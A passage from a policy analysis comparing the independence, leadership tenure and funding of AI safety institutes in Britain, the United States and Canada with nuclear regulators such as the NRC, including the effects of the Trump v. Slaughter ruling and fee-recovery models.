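The government had still not introduced the bill when it abolished the department in July 2026. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) summarised the first announcement as moving AI policy and "engagement with" AISI to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister. This left some doubt about whether the institute itself would move. The next day, the UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes* confirmed that it would, along with AI strategy and the public sector's adoption of AI. The Cabinet Office is therefore AISI's host, although the institute's web pages still named the abolished department at the end of November.

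The move took AISI out of a ministry whose main purpose was growth through technology. Most of that ministry's science and innovation work went to the business department, but AISI did not. That is some progress by the nuclear standard. But the government also created an AI Taskforce in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet to unlock AI's opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". The Cabinet Office now also leads the adoption of AI across the civil service, which makes it a large user of the technology. If AISI found that an AI model used by thousands of civil servants was easy to hijack, the finding would embarrass its own host. Article 8 guards against this kind of conflict because it covers utilization as well as promotion.

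Some of the same people also remain in charge. Narayan moved to the Cabinet Office as AI minister (Privacy Laws & Business, *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*). A committee chair's letter to him that September lists him as a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the business department (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month, Narayan (2026) told another committee that the government's "overriding priority" was the safety and security of the British people. He may well have been sincere, but a minister with two departments will sometimes have to choose between them.

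The overlap was greater for Jade Leung, who was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with helping to build the institute and supporting the government's work on economic growth. In the same announcement, Narayan thanked her for establishing AI growth zones across the country. She has since become AISI's vice-chair and the AI Taskforce's security adviser. The answer to the fourth question is plainly yes, because the government praised one official for both finding the technology's dangers and expanding the industry. Still, nothing suggests that she softened a finding, and a prime minister surely benefits from an adviser who knows the technical evidence.

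### The White House and CAISI

CAISI was initially further from politics than AISI. Its parent, NIST, has a long record of technical work and stands between CAISI and the Commerce Secretary. But the Secretary oversees both NIST and the department's efforts to sell American technology, and in 2025 Secretary Howard Lutnick used that authority to change CAISI's name and emphasis.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage CAISI six months earlier. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department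 had shown the need to bring CAISI's leadership closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

The November Associated Press account, carried by ABC News, describes an informal reporting line, whereas The Information described a planned transfer of three officials. All the sources are anonymous, but they include a current White House official, a senior Commerce official and people who have left government, and they all describe control moving toward the White House. The White House has therefore quite likely gained influence over CAISI, though the exact arrangement remains unclear.

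That uncertainty is a problem for the third question. If CAISI's testers concluded that a new American model could help an amateur break into a power grid, at least four people might have a say in what happened to the finding: Lutnick, Kratsios, Cairncross and the head of NIST, who is also CAISI's acting director. An outsider could not tell which of them had the last word, whereas in a nuclear licensing case the commissioners vote.

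The new managers also have different incentives. Kratsios's office helped write the administration's 2025 plan for American dominance in AI, so his success depends partly on the industry's. Cairncross is responsible for defending the country's networks, and people would blame him if a model helped hackers attack them. Giving Cairncross a say could make CAISI more cautious than it was under Commerce alone. In October, however, President Trump also gave one of the security officials around CAISI a promotional task. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating the government's efforts to maintain American leadership in AI.

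### Canada's commissioner

Canada came close to giving real powers to an AI regulator with almost no separation from the industry ministry. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022 as part of Bill C-27, would have made the minister for innovation and industry responsible for enforcing rules on high-impact AI systems. The minister could have ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could also have named a senior official in the industry department as AI and Data Commissioner and delegated powers to that person.

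The commissioner would not have been independent. The minister would have appointed the commissioner and could have taken back the delegated powers, and the department would have paid for the office. The same minister was responsible for the growth of Canada's AI industry.

In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, a witness told Parliament that the arrangement was worrying because the regulator was "so deeply embedded within the department". The witness suggested that Parliament could appoint the commissioner, or that the government could give the job to the existing Privacy Commissioner, who already had staff and systems, although AI's risks go well beyond privacy. At a minimum, the witness said, the cabinet as a whole could make the appointment, which the bill did not provide for. The witness called that option imperfect but thought it would bring some rules and accountability.

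The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session, and no commissioner ever took office. By then, Canada had opened its AI Safety Institute in the same industry department. Because the bill was never enforced, it provides no evidence that weak separation leads to weak enforcement, but it does show how easily a government can draft strong powers for a commissioner while postponing the question of the commissioner's independence.

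### Does closeness help?

The best case for keeping a testing institute near ministers comes from AISI itself. On 29 November 2026, its two directors warned the Prime Minister that companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

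The next day Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to a committee of senior MPs. According to the transcript in Liam Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the Prime Minister said that his intervention had come from AISI as well as from talks with AI companies and other leaders. He called for international agreement that humans must keep control of AI, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that the latest Budget provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

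This is good evidence that closeness can bring influence, but the letter was a fairly easy test. Burnham had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and a grave warning from his own experts strengthened his case. He asked AISI to publish the letter, but a prime minister might be much slower to ask it to publish a report that criticised the government's favourite AI supplier.

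Access to government is also different from control by it. Under the IAEA's requirements, a nuclear regulator should be able to advise the highest levels of government without taking orders from them on safety. AISI's directors could have sent the same letter from an arm's-length body, though it might have received less attention, since Leung's double role had probably helped build trust between the institute and Downing Street. A government could reduce this drawback of separation by giving the head of an independent institute a regular meeting with the prime minister.

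In Washington, the benefits are still only hoped for. Some people told the Associated Press that a closer link to the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The Information reported that the White House officials had been involved since about April, but in November CAISI's allocation was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

### Is a testing body worth separating?

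A defender of the present arrangements could reply that the convention has good reason to separate only licensing bodies. A licence is worth a lot of money, so people will put heavy pressure on the body that grants it. They have less reason to pressure a tester whose findings cannot block anything.

The Tony Blair Institute's paper reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The institute recommended that AISI be independent of ministers but never become a regulator, because regulatory powers would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body with a productive relationship with industry. On this view, a testing institute's value depends almost entirely on people believing that its results are honest. Britain has a precedent in the National Data Guardian, which issues guidance on health data. It has statutory independence from the health department but no regulatory powers; another body holds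 those.

The paper has the stronger argument, partly because a tester without a veto cannot cause the delays that critics blame on independent nuclear regulators. An institute may also gain powers later. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, including the lack of legal powers to access models and to stop dangerous activity. None of the ten headings concerns AISI's place in government. If Parliament gave those powers to AISI as it is now, a division of the Prime Minister's own ministry could halt a company's product. Ministers would then have much more reason to interfere and to oppose separation.

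### Out of one ministry, into another

The harder objection is that leaving a promotional ministry may only move a body into a more political office. AISI and CAISI both moved closer to the head of government in 2026, and neither became independent. More than one department also promotes AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concludes that the British government as a whole has focused on AI's benefits for growth, although it credits ministers with important steps to reduce risks, especially to national security.

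A prime minister has a better mix of incentives than an industry minister. Voters will blame the head of government for a disaster as well as for a weak economy, and Burnham's warning in November would have been surprising from a minister whose main task was to attract data centres. But those incentives depend on the person, and AISI has served three prime ministers in three years. Sunak founded it with a broad remit, from bias to loss of control. Under Keir Starmer, ministers narrowed that remit and put more weight on growth. Burnham has made loss of control a theme of British diplomacy. An institute this close to the prime minister is likely to change direction with each new leader, whereas nuclear regulators are supposed to apply the same safety standard whoever wins the election.

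AISI's researchers have already changed ministries once in 2026, and another transfer to an ordinary department would repeat the disruption for little gain. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, warned that reorganisations take time and energy and lead to a loss of focus. It noted that the science department had only just recovered from the upheaval of its own creation when the government broke it up.

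A better plan would leave the staff where they are and change who controls them. Parliament could pass a short law that made AISI a separate legal body, barred ministers from altering its findings, and removed growth from its duties. The Cabinet Office could still house it and pass on its funding. This would give clear answers to the third and fourth questions but leave the first two partly political, as they are for nuclear regulators. In the United States, Congress could take CAISI out of the Commerce Department and write similar limits into law, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* the President could probably still dismiss its head.

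## Fixed terms and protection from dismissal

A government can move a regulator out of a promotional ministry and still control it by threatening to dismiss its head. Countries guard against this with fixed terms and with removal protection, a legal rule that an official can be dismissed only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. The United States relied heavily on removal protection for ninety years, but in June 2026 its Supreme Court ended it for nearly every agency that enforces the law. Any American plan for an independent AI regulator now has to work within that ruling.

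### The NRC's five seats

The U.S. Code gives the NRC's commissioners four protections, each against a different kind of pressure.

| Rule | At the NRC | Pressure it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Five years | A President cannot hint that a commissioner's time is up whenever a difficult vote approaches |
| Staggered appointments | One term starts each July | A new President cannot replace the whole commission at once |
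| Party balance | No more than three of the five from one party | A President cannot fill every seat with party allies |
| Dismissal only for cause | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | A commissioner can vote against the President's wishes and keep the job |

The first five commissioners served terms of one, two, three, four and five years, so that one seat would open every year. Anyone who replaces a commissioner who leaves early serves only the rest of that term, which keeps the schedule intact. If nobody leaves early, a President who takes office in January fills one seat that summer and needs about two and a half years to appoint a majority.

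The other rules depend on the rule on dismissal. Suppose a President wants a reactor approved before an election, but three of the five commissioners think its cooling system needs more testing. Under the statute, the President can argue with them or wait for a term to end. If the President could dismiss commissioners at will, firing two of the three would be enough. The remaining three members would still make a quorum, the minimum number needed to act, and would approve the reactor two to one.

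The Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and "For Cause" Removal Provisions* (2026) similarly says that, in American agencies generally, a fixed term alone might discourage a President from removing an official but does not prevent it, while combining it with a for-cause rule has given officials considerable independence. The Service counted 33 federal boards and commissions with at least one full-time member whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. Sixteen of them, including the NRC, had for-cause rules.

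Even as written, the NRC's design has two weak points. The President chooses which commissioner is chair and can take that role away at any time. Commissioners can also serve more than one term, so a commissioner who wants reappointment has a reason to please the White House as their term nears its end.

### The firing of Christopher Hanson

President Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson on 13 June 2025, with four years of Hanson's term left. According to NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), a brief email from the White House personnel office ended his position immediately and gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman later told NPR that organisations are more effective when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

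Trump had first appointed Hanson, a Democrat, in 2020, NOTUS reported. Joe Biden made him chair in 2021 and gave him a second term in 2024. Hanson was the first commissioner a president had fired since the NRC opened in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

The White House did not accuse Hanson of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. It said that leaders should work toward the same goals, which is the kind of reason the for-cause rule is meant to exclude. But nobody has shown that Trump was punishing him for a particular safety decision. The firing came three weeks after the executive orders on nuclear power and looks more like an attempt to make the whole commission follow the administration's policy.

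Some of the criticism came from people who want more reactors. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional association that promotes nuclear technology, warned that removing commissioners arbitrarily creates uncertainty and could delay the expansion of nuclear power. A reactor takes years to plan and then runs for decades, so an owner who benefits from a friendly commission under one president may be harmed by a hostile one under a later president.

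### Trump v. Slaughter

The firing plainly violated the wording of the NRC's statute, but it was illegal only if the Constitution allowed Congress to write such a rule. A case about a different agency decided that question. In March 2025 Trump had fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. He cited no cause and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and the lower courts sided with her because *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 decision, had upheld the FTC's for-cause rule.

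On 29 June 2026, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices ruled against her and three dissented. They held that the FTC's removal protection violates the separation of powers, and they overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the President.
2. The President cannot carry out the laws alone and needs officers to help.
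3. Those officers use the President's power, so they must answer to the President.
4. They answer to the President only if the President can dismiss them at will.

The 1935 Court had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts replied that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them, and sues in the name of the United States.

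Roberts also argued that putting one President in charge makes government accountable, because voters know whom to blame when it goes wrong. He thought freeing an agency from the President often makes it more obedient to Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that accountability is one value among several, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had chosen to balance it against stability and impartiality. She also pointed out that the other protections are much weaker without the for-cause rule. A President can defeat a party-balance requirement, for example, by firing every commissioner from the other party. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' analysis, *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026), litigants may now challenge fixed terms and party-balance rules directly.

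The NRC was not a party to the case, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says only that similar rules at other agencies appear to be on precarious footing. But it is hard to see how the NRC's rule could survive, because the agency has much the same kinds of power as the FTC, and Sotomayor named it among those likely to come under presidential control. Mathews, in The Regulatory Review, treats the NRC's independence as already gone.

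The ruling struck down the FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal but left the agency's powers intact. This worried Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result. In his view, Congress had given agencies enormous powers on the understanding that no President would direct them, and now one person could use all of those powers together against a company or an individual out of favour. The same worry applies to a future AI regulator. If Congress gave a commission the power to block AI models, it would in effect be giving that power to the President, who could use it against a dangerous model or against a company that had backed the other party.

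### The Federal Reserve and lower-ranking officials

On the same day, the Court protected one agency, the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the President may remove them only for cause (*Trump v. Cook*). In August 2025, Trump had tried to remove one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. By five votes to four, the justices upheld the for-cause rule and let Cook stay in office while she fought her removal. They required the President to give a governor notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). They did not decide whether Trump had good cause.

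Lawyers disagree about why the Federal Reserve is different. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads *Cook* as placing it among bodies that exercise no executive power. On that basis alone, the exception might be fairly wide, because the Reserve can seek fines of up to a million dollars a day, and other agencies with enforcement powers might also qualify. But the majority relied heavily on history. The first Congress chartered a national bank whose directors did not answer to the President, and the majority saw the Reserve as its descendant. No nuclear or AI agency has a predecessor from the 1790s.

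The Court left open what happens to lower-ranking officials. American law distinguishes principal officers, such as the members of the FTC, from "inferior officers", who have limited authority and work under a superior. In 1886 and again in 1988, the Court allowed Congress to protect some inferior officers from dismissal. *Slaughter* did not overrule those cases, but Roberts's argument could also apply below the top of an agency, since a junior official who enforces the law also uses the President's power. Sotomayor noted that the government's lawyers accepted that their reasoning applies to inferior officers. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, thinks the decision could lead to similar arguments about civil servants. The courts have not yet gone that far, but Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling could give Trump direct control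 over virtually all federal employees.

### Three imagined AI bodies

Roberts wrote that all that remains of *Humphrey's Executor* is the observation that a body which "exercises no part of the executive power" need not fall under the President's control. He declined to define executive power any further. Three hypothetical bodies help show how much room this leaves for AI oversight: an institute that publishes test results, a board whose ratings trigger a ban, and a commission that grants licences.

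The publishing institute has the best chance because it would test models and report its findings but have no power over any company. Roberts cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, which contrasted the power to sue with powers of an "investigative and informative nature" that help Congress do its work. He added that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it but may not impose them on the President. So the institute should probably sit outside the executive branch and report to Congress, as the Government Accountability Office does. It would then have to persuade the intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories to share classified knowledge that CAISI can get more easily from inside the executive branch.

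Even this institute's protection would not be certain. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Control Over Independent Agencies* (2026) describes the space for informational bodies as narrow. Only five justices signed the part of the opinion that leaves the limits of executive power open, because Justice Clarence Thomas did not join it. Sotomayor's list of threatened agencies includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters and is much closer to a testing institute than to the FTC.

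The ratings board is a harder case. Suppose it grades models from A to E on how much they could help someone make a biological weapon, and a statute bans the release of any model graded E. The board's defenders could say that it only measures and never gives an order, because Congress has already decided what happens to a model graded E. Social Security payments rise automatically with a price index that government statisticians calculate, but few people would say that the statisticians set the payments.

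But a grade of E would keep a product off the market, and assigning it would take a lot of judgment. The board would have to decide which tests count, how hard to attack a model's safeguards, and whether a borderline result is a D or an E. *Slaughter* quotes a line from *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that interpreting a law to implement it is "the very essence" of executing it. *Bowsher* involved a similar arrangement, in which Congress had told the Comptroller General, the head of its audit office, to work out spending cuts that the President then had to order. The Court held that this was executive work, even though the President issued the order. A court would therefore probably let the President dismiss the head of the ratings board.

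Congress could improve the board's chances in two ways, but both have drawbacks. It could write exact tests and thresholds into the statute, which would leave the board little to interpret, but the tests might be out of date within a year. Or it could let the Commerce Secretary decide whether to ban a model after seeing the grade. The board would then look more like the publishing institute, and a politician would make the most important decision.

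The licensing commission has almost no chance of getting removal protection under *Slaughter*. It would decide whether a particular company may release a particular model, which is a very clear case of executing the law against a private party. A licensing body has the greatest need for this protection, but its power to license disqualifies it. The ruling also gives supporters of private auditors an argument, since no President can dismiss a private auditor.

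Congress could still protect a licensing commission in weaker ways. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or a supermajority vote, before an agency can act. If a commission of five needed four votes to issue a licence, and no more than three members could come from one party, the President's party could not approve a model alone. If the President fired the other members, the commission would have too few votes to issue a licence.

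The commission's voting rules would protect safety if companies need approval before releasing a product, but could undermine it if the regulator acts only after release. When a company needs prior approval, as with a reactor, a paralysed commission cannot let the product onto the market, so the company has a strong reason to want the seats filled. When a company may release a model until the regulator objects, as in Europe, a paralysed commission cannot object. Under such a system, a President who wanted lax oversight could get it by firing enough members to break the quorum.

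Congress might also be able to protect CAISI's director under the law on inferior officers, which is unsettled. The director works under the head of NIST and the Commerce Secretary and makes no binding rules. Congress could let the Secretary appoint the director for a fixed term and allow dismissal only for cause. Older cases give this some support, though *Slaughter* has weakened them. But an inferior officer must have a superior, so the director would have to stay under a department that promotes American AI. Congress might therefore have to choose between protecting the director's job and moving CAISI away from that department.

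### CAISI's directors

CAISI's director has no such protection. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over in April 2026 after the removal of Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee. Axios' *Scoop* reported that Fall resigned in July after three months. He was the second director to leave within three months, according to MeriTalk. Arvind Raman, who had headed NIST only since 30 June, also became acting CAISI director. The Commerce Department said it expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks.

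A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. There is no public evidence that anyone forced Fall to leave over a test result, and a fixed term would not have prevented a resignation. But a requirement to appoint the director for five years would have made it harder for the government to fill the post with a temporary appointee.

The vacancy also shows the disadvantage of having a single director. The NRC's remaining commissioners still had a quorum and knew the pending cases after Hanson left, but when Fall left CAISI, the top job passed to someone three weeks into running a much larger agency. Losing a director matters more at CAISI than it would at a regulator with legal powers, because a company's lawyers may be slow to trust a new director with unreleased models. An acting head who wants the permanent post also has a reason not to annoy the people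 who will make the appointment.

### What other countries allow

The constitutional obstacle to protecting regulators from dismissal is specific to the United States. France's nuclear safety authority has five commissioners who serve six-year terms, and the government cannot dismiss them because it dislikes their decisions. Their terms are not renewable, so they are not tempted to please whoever controls reappointment. An American commission could adopt non-renewable terms even after *Slaughter*, but they would do little to protect a commissioner whom the President can fire at any time.

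The EU's General Data Protection Regulation similarly lets a country dismiss a member of its data protection authority only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions for the job. In 2014, under an earlier law, the EU's top court ruled that Hungary had acted illegally by ending its data protection supervisor's term early. The EU also expects independent oversight abroad. Its 2023 agreement on sending personal data to the United States relied on the FTC's independence, according to Morgan Lewis.

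The EU has not given its own AI Office the same protection. The Office's head is an ordinary Commission official, and the Commission can move them to another post. Britain's Parliament could give the head of AISI a fixed term and protection from dismissal without cause in a few clauses of legislation, and no British court could strike those clauses down the way the FTC's protection was struck down in *Slaughter*.

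### Was tenure only a paper protection?

MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, argues that the United States has lost less than it seems. Presidents already controlled independent commissions by choosing the chair, who sets the agenda. At the Federal Communications Commission, the chair under Barack Obama imposed the net neutrality rules and the chair in Trump's first term promptly repealed them, even though commissioners were supposedly safe from dismissal. Presidents have long been able to dismiss the head of the Food and Drug Administration at will, yet they have mostly left decisions on particular drugs to its scientists. MacCarthy has proposed a new agency to regulate technology companies and would still give it a commission with members from both parties, but thinks custom does more than law to keep politicians out of technical work.

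This is a good argument about general policy, but it is weaker for decisions about one reactor or one AI model, which removal protection mainly guards. MacCarthy concedes that a President can now remove a commissioner who is about to vote the "wrong" way. The chair's power also had limits at the NRC. In 2011 four commissioners complained about Gregory Jaczko, the chairman the President had chosen, and they might have been much quieter if the President could have fired them for it.

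MacCarthy is probably right that regulators' independence has owed much to presidential restraint. Gorsuch notes that members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had no written protection from removal, and that in practice this generally did not compromise their independence. Hanson did have written protection, but it failed as soon as a President was willing to ignore it. However, presidential restraint developed over decades in which the courts also backed the law, and it is a poor substitute for legal protection at a new body. CAISI is three years old, and presidents have had little time to form a habit of leaving its director alone.

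## Who pays for the regulator

A regulator whose head is safe from dismissal can still run out of money. Where the money comes from, who decides how much, and who can stop it are separate questions, though people often discuss funding as a single choice between the industry and the taxpayer. Reactor owners, for instance, supply most of the NRC's money but have no vote on its budget.

Most regulators get their money from appropriations, fee recovery, or both. An appropriation is money that a legislature votes for an agency, usually a year at a time and out of general taxation. Fee recovery means charging the firms that the agency regulates.

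| Body | Where the money comes from | Who decides how much | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Mostly fees from reactor owners and other licence holders | Congress | Congress and, within legal limits, the White House budget office |
| CAISI | Taxpayers | Congress sets a ceiling | Congress, and the officials who approve NIST's spending |
| AISI | Taxpayers | The Treasury and the host ministry | Ministers |
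| EU AI Office | The EU budget | The Commission, within a budget that EU governments and the European Parliament approve | The Commission's leaders |

### How the NRC charges reactors

Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) $971.5 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The agency's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets out how it recovers most of that money. Federal law requires the NRC to recover about 100 percent of its budget, excluding certain costs such as homeland security work and fee exemptions for universities. These exclusions total $152.6 million. Licence holders and applicants must pay nearly all of the rest, $818.8 million, or 84 percent of the whole budget.

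Nuclear companies pay the NRC in two ways. The NRC charges $337 an hour for staff time spent on a particular company's application or inspection, and expects to collect $188.2 million in these and similar service fees. It also charges annual fees to cover everything else, such as research and writing rules. The 95 operating power reactors share $527.6 million of this equally, or $5.554 million each. A further charge for spent fuel and decommissioning raises the annual fee to $5.879 million per reactor.

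Congress fixes the total first, then the NRC subtracts the service fees it expects and collects the rest through annual fees. This order protects the NRC's independence because the agency gains nothing by approving more reactors or prolonging a review, and an owner who dislikes a decision cannot pay less in protest. When the NRC expected fewer billable hours in 2026, partly because of faster reviews and a government shutdown, it raised the annual fee to compensate.

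More than half of the hourly rate that the NRC charges companies pays for overhead, such as management and support staff. When reviewers leave, the NRC spreads this overhead over fewer billable hours. The rate rose from $318 to $337 largely because the agency had lost staff, even though the costs it covers fell by 3.3 percent. Congress has shielded developers of advanced reactors from most of this effect by setting them a reduced rate, now $154.

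Two caps limit what the NRC can charge. By law, the annual fee per reactor should stay, as far as practicable, below its 2015 level adjusted for inflation. That limit is now $6.537 million, and the present fee is almost $1 million below it. The 2026 rule also caps the total service fee for many individual reviews, as President Trump ordered in May 2025. Capping review fees makes bills predictable, but it may also give reviewers a reason to stop asking questions when the billable hours run out.

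The US Food and Drug Administration also charges its industry, but drug companies have more say over the terms. Its drug fee programme expires every five years unless Congress renews it. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates with the companies over fees and performance goals, including review times. No company can buy an approval this way, but the industry can bargain for faster reviews because the agency needs the programme to continue. Reactor owners can only comment on the NRC's fee rule or lobby Congress.

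### What the AI bodies receive

The annual fees from two American reactors would cover CAISI's budget, and Congress has not guaranteed it a minimum. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's current funding at $11.0 million. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, the statement accompanying the 2026 budget directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's research on AI, but only "up to" $10 million to CAISI.

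AISI's budget is far larger. DSIT (2025), the science ministry that then housed the institute, planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four financial years. At the exchange rate used in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), £60 million is about $80 million, or seven to eight times CAISI's budget. The gap is about to widen, because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI in October, without saying what period it covers. If the government spread it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI would have £100 million a year.

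The European Commission pays for the EU AI Office as part of a much larger department, so the Office's resources are easier to measure in staff than in money. It employs more than 140 people, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended that, by 2030, it have at least 160 people just to supervise general-purpose models.

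The Trump administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million in 2027. The request supports testing commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but Gates and Szakal also list the "global adoption of American AI" and American market dominance among its aims. If Congress agrees, CAISI will have more money for safety testing and a stronger duty to promote the industry. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

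Much of the pressure to give CAISI more money comes from outside government. Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations (2026), including safety groups, universities and software companies, wrote to House appropriators in April asking for more. ABC News reported that OpenAI has also asked policymakers to increase CAISI's funding. This is some evidence that developers don't always want a weak tester, although a company that hopes to avoid a regulator with legal powers may be happy to see a voluntary body grow.

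### A regulator with six payers

Fee recovery looks attractive for AI at first because the companies are rich. Suppose Congress creates an AI regulator with a budget of $100 million, about a tenth of the NRC's, and makes six frontier developers pay for all of it. In the table, the largest company's revenue is close to what Christoph's figures imply for Alphabet, and the other revenues are invented.

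| Developer | Annual revenue | Equal share | Equal share as part of revenue | Share in proportion to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $350 billion | $16.7 million | 0.005% | $50 million |
| B | $210 billion | $16.7 million | 0.008% | $30 million |
| C | $70 billion | $16.7 million | 0.02% | $10 million |
| D | $42 billion | $16.7 million | 0.04% | $6 million |
| E | $21 billion | $16.7 million | 0.08% | $3 million |
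| F | $7 billion | $16.7 million | 0.24% | $1 million |

The charge is trivial for all six companies. If they split it equally, F pays the largest share of its revenue, about 0.25 percent. If the regulator charges in proportion to revenue, each company pays 0.014 percent.

A company smaller than F would find an equal split much harder to bear. Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes a draft bill that would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under an equal split, a company just above that line would owe 3.3 percent of its revenue, enough to discourage it from entering the market. Charging by revenue solves this problem, but it makes the regulator depend heavily on its largest payer.

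Losing a payer affects the regulator far more than the charge affects the payer. If six companies pay equal shares, the regulator loses a sixth of its budget when one leaves. If they pay in proportion to revenue and company A leaves, the regulator loses half its budget and might have to dismiss half its testers. Company A may therefore influence the regulator without ever threatening to leave.

By comparison, if one of the 95 American reactors closed, the NRC would lose about 1 percent of what it collects in annual reactor fees. It would recover the money by charging each of the other 94 about $59,000 more. But the NRC is more exposed to the loss of a company than to the loss of a single reactor. Constellation runs about a fifth of the fleet, so its departure would cut the NRC's reactor fee income by roughly the same share as one company's exit would cut the AI regulator's income under an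 equal split.

The NRC is safer mainly because its payers can't easily leave and the rest must cover the shortfall if one does. Constellation can't move its reactors abroad, and it would lose billions of dollars in electricity sales if it shut them down in protest. Congress could give an AI regulator similar protection by making the fee a condition of selling advanced models in the United States. Company A would surely not give up the American market to avoid a $50 million bill. If it did, a rule like the NRC's would double the other five companies' bills, but B would still pay less than 0.03 percent of its revenue.

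The same plan would be riskier for a smaller country. A developer might well delay a launch in Canada or Britain to pressure the government, since it would lose only a small part of its sales. A voluntary fee would be even worse, because a company could stop paying at any time without losing any sales.

### Buying favor and starving the regulator

The standard worry about fee recovery is that a regulator will be lenient with the companies that fund it. This is most likely when a company can affect how much the regulator receives. A tester that competes for customers has a strong reason to please them, but an NRC inspector does not, because the reactor owner must pay the same annual fee whatever the inspector reports.

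Owners who want lower bills can still act together to press Congress for a smaller NRC or a tighter cap on fees. AI developers would have much less reason to do this, because the bills in the example are so small that halving them would save almost nothing. They might still want the regulator to have a smaller budget if it meant fewer inspections, but they would want that just as much if taxpayers paid.

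The reverse worry is that politicians will underfund a regulator that depends on appropriations. In its budget request for 2026, NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, sought $831.9 million, a decrease of about $628 million. Congress instead gave NIST $1.85 billion, though more than a third of that went to local projects chosen by members of Congress. Lawmakers protected the agency from the White House's proposed cut, but they could as easily have cut its budget themselves.

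After Congress votes to fund an agency, the agency may still have to wait to use the money. In June 2026, more than eight months into the fiscal year, Gates and Szakal listed NIST's spending plan for that year as under review by the executive branch. Such reviews may be routine, and there is no evidence that this one held back money for CAISI. But a slow review could delay a contract for the computing power needed to test a model until after the model has come out.

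Fee recovery protects the NRC from underfunding less than it seems to, because Congress still sets the agency's total budget each year. It does remove deficit reduction as a motive for cuts. If Congress cut $50 million from the NRC's fee-funded work, most of the savings would go to reactor owners rather than taxpayers, so a politician trying to reduce the deficit would have little reason to support the cut. However, the savings to reactor owners would give a politician who wanted to please the nuclear industry more reason to support it.

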